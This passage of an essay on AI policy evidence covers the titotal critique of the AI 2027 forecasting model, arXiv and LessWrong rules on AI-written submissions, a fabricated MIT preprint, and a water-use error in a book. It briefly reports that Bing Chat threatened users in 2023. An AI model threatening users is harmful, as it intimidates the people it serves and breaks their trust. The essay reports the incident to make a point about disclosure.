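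Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before governments regulate AI. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" measures, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, arguing that estimates of the risk from AGI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against, and that policymakers should not act on such estimates.

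*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. After its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many have taken money from the industry. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence."

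The historical comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is misusing it. The warnings about tobacco and global warming turned out to be right, but someone who doubted a false alarm would have used the same words as the doctor.

The argument is stronger in its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying a ban. But uncertainty is a reason to introduce process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

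They list fifteen such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, they counted nine fully in place in the European Union and no more than three in any of the six countries they compared it with.

Critics may answer that paperwork is a burden and that a reporting rule will eventually lead to a ban. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to meet the most demanding requirements, such as risk assessments. If reports later persuade lawmakers to pass a ban, the evidence will have served its purpose. This is convincing for a registration form, but an independent assessment costs much more, and a small developer might struggle to pay for one. A process rule can therefore also need evidence that its benefits are worth the cost.

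Those who favour a higher bar can reply that Casper and colleagues exaggerate the disagreement. Bommasani and his co-authors applied their high standard only to highly committal policies, and the same article called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the article gave regulators no particular role in these measures. They also criticise it for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to AI businesses. In 2025, Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* that policy should draw on evidence and speed up its production, which is close to the case for process rules.

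The two sides still disagree about substantive rules for risks that have no past record. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid acting on speculative estimates. Casper and colleagues reply that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that scientists looked for damage to the ozone layer because someone had predicted it. The lack of past cases also makes it hard to show that a risk is small. But that doesn't help a legislature choose a ban that would reduce the risk, and a wrong ban can be harmful to keep and hard to repeal.

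Requiring peer-reviewed proof would not remove this uncertainty, since reviewers miss many errors even in medical papers that use a standard method. It would also favor the companies that hold most of the data. Independent researchers can seldom measure how often an AI system fails in use, but they could check a risk assessment that its developer had to publish.

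## What happened when an outsider checked the AI 2027 forecast?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which companies build superhuman AI in 2027. It predicted that such AI would change the world more in a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It has two endings, one in which the race to build AI continues and one in which the race slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and Scott Alexander wrote a popular blog, so they started with contacts and an audience.

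AI 2027 supported its story with five research supplements and the code for a model of when the technology would arrive. No journal reviewed this work, but the authors said hundreds of people had commented before publication. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, at first planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail. But it kept spreading, and a YouTube video about it got millions of views, so titotal read the code. On 19 June, titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which was almost as long as the supplement it criticised. titotal had written it in spare time and claimed some familiarity with AI but no expertise. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had checked a draft for factual errors.

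### A curve that always reaches infinity

The critique covers the supplement that forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR times people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. In early 2025, the best AI had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

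The forecasters guessed what time horizon a superhuman coder would need and calculated when the trend would reach it. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and another forecaster chose a month and a half. They also had to guess the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a weight of 45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

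4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in January 2029, 45 months after April 2025, whatever the starting time horizon. The forecasters then moved that date earlier by assuming that AI would speed up AI research.

A Reddit user had already tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. On this curve, the first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds takes about 52 doublings, or just under 45 months. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years.

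Nobody believed that AI was limited to 15-nanosecond tasks, but the test shows that the date on which the curve reaches infinity depends only on the length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, and the 10% by which each later doubling is shorter than the last. If that reduction were 5%, the curve would reach infinity in 90 months, and at 15% it would take 30 months. The forecasters ran the model with many different first doubling times, but they always used 10% for the reduction and did not explain why.

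titotal accepted that a curve can break down eventually and still be a reasonable approximation for a few years. But the authors would then need some reason to prefer this curve to others. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points and found almost no difference in how well they matched. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months at that date.

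### What the authors corrected

Lifland replied within five hours. He thanked titotal, admitted several mistakes and offered a $500 award, but did not expect the critique to change the team's overall forecast significantly. He later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. Lifland had already put a revised model on the website without announcing it. The new version gave later dates and no longer fixed the reduction at 10%.

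The AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, about six months after the critique. The authors had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each through a reward they had advertised for finding errors. Correcting all the errors the two had found, along with a few small changes by the authors, moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These figures use Lifland's inputs.

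One bug accounted for about nine months. In the model, AI tools made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the extra speed, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Research would then be 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, so in the published model AI accelerated its own development much too early.

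titotal discovered the problem by running the calculation backwards. For 2022, it gave a research speed of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The authors had not tried this before publishing, and say that they would have found and fixed the bug if they had.

The AI 2027 team also made a mistake in its publicity. A graph on its website, versions of which Alexander and Kokotajlo shared as new AI models came out, did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland admitted that the graph was only meant to give a rough idea. Months after the critique, the team found another bug in the graph that made its curve rise too quickly in 2025. They apologised, but pointed out that a curve from the real model would have made the new results look like stronger support for their forecast.

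titotal made mistakes too. The critique originally accused the authors of leaving an important input out of their write-up, and titotal withdrew the accusation after learning that it was in a table.

### What the authors still defend

The authors reject most of the other criticisms and now think they should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%. They argue that an AI better than people at every coding task could complete any task that people can, however long. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. They also argue that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project would need to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

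titotal doubted that longer tasks become easier in this way, because AI systems learn from examples and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The argument from infinite horizons also says little about the next few years. The authors themselves admit that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI surpasses people, though they think this unlikely.

The forecasters have a better answer to the 15-nanosecond test. They think the length of a doubling depends on what the AI can already do, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double it and 163 years to reach an infinite one. This removes the absurd result, but the forecasters still have to guess how quickly doublings speed up. Lifland later estimated this from his own coding experience.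 Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30% less.

The two sides also disagree about what a model this uncertain is good for. titotal had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027, objected to this, and advised them to choose plans that would work however AI developed. The authors replied that people cannot avoid making assumptions about the future of AI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to consider whether there will still be work for lawyers. They think a rough model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

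A commenter on the critique disagreed, citing *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error. Putting numbers on a guess can make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. The AI 2027 forecast now includes a notice that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", but readers would have benefited more from seeing this in April.

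### Was this peer review?

In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen called the episode a vindication of his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought it proved the opposite. "This is the peer! This is the review!" Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The authors had published their reasoning, a critic had found mistakes, and the authors were correcting them. Mowshowitz praised the critique's substance but objected to the word "bad" in its title, and noted that titotal regularly wrote posts debunking claims about AI. Any bias against such claims mattered little here, since readers could check the arithmetic and code themselves.

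The blogger dynomight (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, also preferred the public exchange. In dynomight's account of academic publishing, authors hide the flaws in their papers, busy reviewers glance at the papers, and readers who later notice something odd get no reply to their emails. dynomight imagined a better system, roughly like what had happened with AI 2027, in which Alice posts an idea, Bob asks questions and publishes a critique, Alice accepts part of it, and other people join in.

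A journal probably would not have caught the main bug. Hundreds of people had already commented on AI 2027, and one participant in the debate thought its review before publication was the most intense they knew of. The bug survived, probably because few of those people examined the code. Reviewers at medical journals miss most errors even in ordinary papers, and to find this bug a reviewer would have had to run the model backwards, as titotal did.

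But Cowen's side has a strong argument about timing. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that journals try to provide careful criticism before publication. titotal's critique appeared eleven weeks after AI 2027, and the authors' full answer about eight months after it. By then, many readers had formed an opinion and might never see the corrections. The authors reply, correctly, that the story went viral, not the timelines model. But they had published the model partly to show why 2027 was plausible, so its errors affected one reason for taking the story seriously.

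AI 2027's fame also helped attract scrutiny, as fame does on forums. titotal read the code only because so many people were watching and reading about AI 2027. One of dynomight's readers said that machine learning already works partly the way dynomight recommends, and that critics in that field concentrate on famous papers.

The policy graduate with an ordinary job could also have written a critique like this. titotal needed only public code, the skill to understand about 300 lines of it, and authors who would answer questions. An outsider with equally good objections to a think tank's private model could not have run the model to test them. LessWrong readers gave titotal's critique more votes than anything Mowshowitz had ever posted there.

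### The forecast against events

The first year's results suggested that AI 2027 had predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph, so the graph had made the forecast look worse than it was.

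In 2026, the forecasters moved their dates forward again and changed milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Source of forecast | Milestone | Median date |
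|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original time-horizon model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| December 2025 | The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

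The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and people who disagree about the superexponential curve can get vastly different dates. titotal had raised similar objections. The three now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extend that trend.

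New analysis has also cast doubt on the time horizon measure. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An AI's time horizon could therefore have grown very quickly across that range without a similar improvement in ability. This supports titotal's warning against assuming that a recent burst of growth would continue. It does not settle whether tasks lasting months or years get easier, since the longest tasks in METR's set in late 2025 took people about 30 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work at METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI abilities are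 becoming harder to measure.

The biggest change came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This kind of acceleration had come five months earlier than in the AI 2027 story. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

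The authors' later, slower models therefore predicted too late a date for AI to speed up AI research, and the original date for a superhuman coder looks far more plausible than it did after the corrections. The bug was still a mistake, and the authors could not have known that it would push the forecast in the direction that events later took.

The November surprise supports titotal's complaint that the authors were too sure of their models, although this time they had expected too little progress. But it also counts against titotal's own confidence that a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself through better programs rather than more hardware, would not work. METR's estimate suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though it does not show how far this can go without more hardware. titotal had also drawn six possible curves for the time horizon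 without endorsing any. The one that continued METR's long-term trend predicted a superhuman coder in 2031 or 2035, depending on the horizon required, and now looks slow.

Most other forecasters were too cautious as well. Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found the same pattern as in the 2022 tournament, with superforecasters further off than AI experts. The public also did badly, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. People who dismissed AI 2027 as hype because of its early date relied on an instinct that has since proved unreliable, but titotal's objections to the code were correct whatever the date turns out to be.

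The forecast has not come true yet. In its story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts most of METR's findings but thinks people have concluded too much from them. Tadepalli sees them as evidence that AI can automate AI research, but thinks an AI that excels at this may still lack the data it needs to surpass experts in other fields. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, the forecast could be correct about the superhuman coder and still be wrong about the superintelligence that follows it.

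## Do screening rules on forums and preprint servers keep out misinformed work?

titotal needed nobody's approval to publish a critique of AI 2027. Most places that host such work do have moderators, though, and several have tightened their rules since 2025, because AI can now turn out a long, plausible essay in minutes. The moderators mainly look at who or what wrote a text and what kind of text it is. They seldom have time to find out whether its claims are true.

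### arXiv's rules

arXiv holds nearly 3 million manuscripts, Jones (2026) reports. Its moderators check that a submission is scholarly and belongs in its subject area. The computer science section's rule against unreviewed review articles and position papers, announced in *Attention Authors*, came after AI had helped people produce a flood of review articles, many of them little better than lists of references with notes.

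arXiv's computer science section accepts position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment or a proof, only after peer review at a journal or conference. This rule covers a large part of AI policy research, because arXiv files papers on computing and public policy in that section, under "Computers and Society". A researcher who measures how often an AI model gives dangerous advice can post the result without peer review, but a paper arguing from that result that governments should license the model has to be reviewed first. The rule may therefore delay a sound argument while letting a wrong measurement through. Governments often accept comments on a proposed regulation for only a month or two, which is less time than even a fast conference needs to review a paper.

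The endorsement rule of 21 January 2026 affects first-time authors of any kind of paper. arXiv's Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam, told Jones it was an attempt to stop a growing number of fraudulent submissions. An endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the same area within the past five years. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper, and to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. It does not expect them to check whether the paper is correct. An endorser may therefore stop a complete amateur, but a well-read author whose paper contains a false statistic would probably get through.

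arXiv suggests that students ask their thesis adviser. The policy graduate has no adviser in AI and would have to write to a stranger. Monperrus, a computer scientist who receives many such requests, puts people through three tests before endorsing them, beginning with a LinkedIn profile whose owner has verified their identity. Monperrus wants to help genuine researchers who know no endorser, but says that AI has increased the number of requests. Endorsers get nothing for this work, and some of them may simply ignore strangers.

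An independent researcher sent arXiv a formal objection in January 2026 and published the exchange as *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher argued that the endorsement rule disadvantages some groups and proposed a provisional route in which arXiv staff would review papers by people without an endorser. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv answered that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, but the proposal addresses a real weakness of the rule. An author's chances depend on whom they know as well as on what they have written, which also affects a doctoral student at a small university whose adviser doesn't post on arXiv.

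arXiv has also introduced a penalty that is more closely tied to accuracy. Authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension. After that, heise online reports, arXiv will publish their work only if a reputable journal or conference has accepted it. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that do not exist and notes that the AI left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. A moderator can check a reference in a minute, and the penalty applies to a famous professor as much as to a beginner. Research integrity experts welcomed it but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on such a scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

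Authors whom arXiv turns away can still publish elsewhere. Stanford's repository is only for people at Stanford, but Zenodo, where the open letter was posted, accepts uploads from anyone. The policy graduate could use Zenodo, a newsletter or a personal website, or submit a position paper to one of the machine-learning conferences that review them. The graduate would mainly lose readers, because AI researchers look for new papers on arXiv, though someone who already has a large following would lose far fewer.

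### What forum moderators check

On LessWrong, moderators read a newcomer's first post or comment before it appears, and they tell newcomers to think of a first post as a kind of job application. They get many submissions a day and have little time for each, so they advise authors to make the main point clear in the first few sentences. Unlike arXiv's endorsers, they publish their reasons for rejecting posts. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes reading these reasons to learn what was unacceptable, and being surprised that so many posts were rejected because moderators thought an AI had written them.

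*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* forbids first-time writers from including any AI-written text. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) It originally allowed established users to publish AI-assisted writing if they had verified everything in it, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators admitted that the policy had amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

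Established users must now put any text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. Software estimates whether an AI wrote the text outside those blocks and automatically rejects posts that score too high, whoever submitted them. Authors may still use AI for research and light editing.

The moderators restrict AI-written text mainly because they want posts to be the author's testimony. If an author writes that a result was surprising, readers learn something about the author's thinking, and they can ask why the author is confident of a claim. Someone who let an AI write the sentence may discover, when asked, that they don't believe it. The rule could therefore reduce careless falsehoods, but it can let through sincere mistakes and exclude an accurate AI-written summary of a law.

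Neel Nanda, a well-known AI safety researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He had dictated them, had an AI tidy the text in his style, and then edited the result. He would have broken the rule or published elsewhere rather than label them as AI writing. A moderator replied that all four looked fine and that the detector would not have flagged them. Moderators were also willing to check heavily edited posts before publication and let some authors skip the label. A newcomer who worked the same way might be blocked by the ban on AI text in first posts.

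Such a ban hurts some people more than others. One LessWrong user, who relied on the AI system Claude to turn unusual thoughts into ordinary prose, reported that a comment they wrote with Claude's help had 13 votes, while one they wrote without it in the same discussion had 1. Two comments are weak evidence, but some people who write awkwardly, or in a second language, probably know a great deal about a foreign ministry or a power grid.

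Detection also gets harder as AI writing improves. In 2025, a LessWrong moderator said that telling AI text from human writing had become a lot harder within a month or two, and expected the moderators to lose the ability before many more months passed. Disclosure rules may do little without enforcement. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites an analysis in which about 70% of academic journals had a policy on AI writing. Authors rarely disclosed using AI, and the analysis detected no difference in AI-assisted writing between journals with and without a policy.

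Removing all screening would not necessarily help outsiders. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed* is by a daily reader of the Effective Altruism Forum who wants to give new users a chance and perhaps vote for their posts. But a long, complicated post by a new user with no votes is usually AI-generated, and there may be 15 or 20 posts a day to get through, so the reader finds even the titles tiring. If readers respond by skipping everything from unknown names, a thoughtful newcomer loses the audience that an open forum was supposed to provide.

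Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. Everyone else posts on LessWrong, and members or moderators can promote the posts and comments they consider relevant and good enough. An outsider may not know what standard a post has to meet, or whom to ask if nobody promotes it. But a mistaken rejection harms the author less than it would at arXiv, because the post stays on LessWrong, where critics and later readers can still find it.

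### What happens when bad submissions triple

Suppose people submit 1,000 policy papers to a platform and 50 of them are good. If the moderators accept 80% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones, they publish 40 good papers and 95 bad ones, so about 30% of the published papers are good.

Suppose AI writing triples the number of bad papers, from 950 to 2,850, and the moderators judge as well as before. They still publish 40 good papers but also 285 bad ones, so only 12% of what they publish is good. To get back to 30% without losing any more good papers, they would have to accept only 95 of the 2,850 bad ones, or 3.3%.

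If moderators restore the 30% share just by being stricter, they will also reject more good papers. Suppose they score each paper, and the scores of good and bad papers follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width. If they currently accept 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones, they would have to raise the passing score until they accept about 55% of the good papers and 2.3% of the bad ones.

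| | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI writing | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
| Three times as many bad papers, same passing score | 40 of 50 | 285 of 2,850 | 12% |
| Three times as many bad papers, higher passing score | about 27 of 50 | about 65 of 2,850 | 30% |

Readers would find the platform as reliable as before, but the moderators would turn away about 23 good papers instead of 10.

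The numbers are invented. AI may also help people write more good papers, and if good and bad papers both tripled, the share would stay at 30%, though moderators would have three times as much to read. AI can help with that reading, since a platform could give every submission a detailed AI review at little cost. If the reviews made judgements more accurate, moderators could reject more bad papers without losing more good ones.

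arXiv saves its moderators a lot of reading by turning away every unreviewed position paper, but this rule doesn't separate good papers from bad ones. The endorsement rule has a similar weakness if many good authors lack contacts. In the simulation of machine-learning conferences described earlier, a limit on newcomers' submissions blocked many papers without improving the selection. However, if most submissions from strangers are AI-written and most of those are bad, an author's lack of contacts is some evidence that the paper is bad, and moderators with no time to read have some reason to use it.

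### A preprint from MIT

These rules put most of the burden on unknown authors. But one of the most influential false findings about AI in recent years came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics there, posted an arXiv preprint describing 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. It claimed that the company had given some of the scientists an AI tool for designing materials before others, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, with most of the benefit going to scientists who were already the most productive.

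Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the preprint in a newspaper story quoted in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, said, "It's fantastic," and David Autor said, "I was floored." A witness cited the preprint in testimony to Congress the month it appeared, and *Nature* reported on it within weeks.

On 27 March 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented the study to members of Congress as one of three case studies. Five days later, European Central Bank president Lagarde (2025) used it in her speech *The transformative power of AI* as evidence that AI helps high performers most when the work is complex.

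By then, several people at MIT had known of serious doubts for weeks. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a *Wall Street Journal* article from November 2025, that Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Autor and Acemoglu on 5 January to question the paper's integrity. The technology seemed to him too advanced for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Both companies later told the *Journal* that they had not run the experiment or shared any data.

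The professors took the case to an MIT committee in February. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research. Dugan and Lahart write that the author appears to have invented the whole study. He told fellow students that he had used real company data and faked only the agreement allowing him to use it.

The screening rules described above probably would not have stopped this paper. It was an economics paper that reported an experiment, not a position paper. If arXiv had required an endorsement, the author could have asked professors who were praising the work to journalists. He had also submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where reviewers might have raised doubts, but reviewers usually have to assume that an author's data exist.

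Elkan was an outsider to economics, but he had been a managing director at Goldman Sachs and led machine-learning teams at Amazon. His doubts mostly required general knowledge of the industry. He raised them in a private email and MIT investigated in confidence, so the public heard nothing for more than four months. The briefing to Congress and Lagarde's speech both came during that time. By contrast, titotal's criticism of AI 2027 was public from the day it was finished. MIT did have reasons for secrecy, since privacy law protects students and an early announcement could have ruined an innocent student.

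The damage was uneven. The Congressional Research Service removed the study from its briefing and explained why, in an update dated the same day as MIT's statement. This changed the briefing's message, because both remaining studies found that AI helped less experienced workers more, and the MIT paper had been the exception. Lagarde had also cited studies of investing and of running a business, so her argument did not depend on the preprint alone. The central bank's transcript of her speech lists the preprint in a footnote without mentioning that MIT has disowned it.

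### A thousandfold error about water

The journalist Karen Hao made a more ordinary mistake in *Empire of AI*, a popular book about OpenAI and the AI industry published in May 2025. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. Google's filing listed 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. Hao divided this by 5,097,946 litres, the residents' yearly use according to a government document, and got 1,045.

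The document labelled the figure as litres, but it was in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres, so the true ratio was 1.045. Anyone with a calculator could have noticed something was wrong, since 5,097,946 litres a year is about 0.16 litres per resident per day, less than a cup. With the correct units, it is about 159 litres.

Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, did this kind of check and guessed that somebody had confused the units. Andy Masley runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and told a journalist that he was no expert on water but "just some guy", according to Undark (2025). He believed he was the first to notice the error, although Hao's book had nearly a thousand Amazon reviews when he wrote and she had repeated the claim in an interview with *Tech Policy Press*.

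Hao replied to Masley in November and investigated with a collaborator in Chile. In a post on 17 December, Hao (2025) confirmed the error, published the corrected line, credited Masley and took full responsibility for not checking whether the document's numbers made sense. She also changed a sentence saying that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That was an estimate of how much water people would withdraw from rivers and other sources, and most of that water goes back. The study Hao cited put consumption at about a tenth as much.

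Masley got some things wrong. He said the book's ratio was about 4,500 times too high, partly because he assumed that the data centre would use only about a fifth of its permitted water, as Google's centres in one Oregon town had done. Hao kept Google's own figure, arguing that researchers don't agree on what discount to apply and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Masley also made an arithmetic error, since 3.8 million litres a day is about 1.39 billion a year, not the 1.77 billion he gives. This barely affects his conclusion that the data centre would have added about 3% to demand on the local water system.

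The error greatly exaggerated a real local problem, and the corrected figure is still large. Undark points out that requesting more water for one building than a whole town's residents use is serious in a country with a long drought, and that Google halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change. Experts told the magazine that people often exaggerate the water use of data centres in general, but that it can be a big problem in dry places.

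A commercial publisher printed Hao's claim, so it never had to pass screening by a preprint server or forum. Masley needed no permission to publish his reply. If he had written it as a position paper for arXiv's computer science section, it would have had to pass peer review first, and the correction might have taken much longer.

### Where false claims come from

In both cases, the person who made the false claim had a respected institution or publisher behind them, and the person who noticed the error worked outside the field. But famous cases leave out most of the errors that outsiders make, so these two don't show that insiders are usually wrong and outsiders usually right. People heard about these errors because the people who made them were prominent. If an unknown blogger had made the same mistake about Chilean water, few people would have repeated it and probably nobody would have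 written a correction.

The number of people a paper misleads depends on its reach as well as its accuracy. If an unknown author is wrong ten times as often as a well-known one but has a thousandth of the readers, the well-known author still misleads a hundred times as many people. This is a reason to spend more effort on checking claims that are already spreading, whoever made them, than on keeping obscure papers off the internet. But an obscure paper can become famous later, and a chatbot or a hurried aide may repeat a claim regardless of who made it.

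Established organisations also publish mistaken rules about AI. *Six misconceptions about large language models* examines the AI policies of major publishers and psychology associations and finds that they often assume the company providing an AI system can always access what users type into it. Whether it can depends on how the system runs and what it stores. A hospital that followed such a policy might ban a system running entirely on its own computers.

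Nobody appears to have measured how often false claims about AI reach policymakers, or who makes them. The closest systematic study is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which examines the evidence in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. The research cited was split almost evenly between preprints and peer-reviewed articles, and every type of commenter cited both, so changes to arXiv's rules can affect what regulators read. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

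The study does not test whether any of this evidence was true. It also offers little evidence about ordinary outsiders, because the researchers excluded attachments shorter than two pages, which they considered unlikely to contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. A false claim may also have no effect on a rule even if an agency cites it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text.

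Evidence from other subjects suggests that peer review does not keep false claims out of policy documents either. Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023), in *The spread of retracted research into policy literature*, used three databases to trace retracted papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) cites their work as evidence that such papers appear in public policy documents. In a study of tobacco regulation mentioned in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, opponents of new rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had not passed peer review or that had conflicts of interest. Regulators may therefore learn more about a commenter's evidence from what the commenter stands to gain than from whether the commenter has an institutional affiliation.

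To learn whether outsiders mislead governments more often, researchers would have to randomly sample claims about AI from hearings, briefings and public comments, check each one, and trace the false ones to whoever first made them. They would also need to count the true claims from the same kinds of authors. Without that count, a long list of outsiders' mistakes could just mean that outsiders write a lot.

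## How do money and training places decide who takes part?

Publishing a policy paper online costs almost nothing, but writing one can take months, and the author needs an income in the meantime. The policy graduate could write in the evenings, as titotal did, or look for a grant or fellowship. The people who award these already have more applications than they can read carefully.

### Who pays

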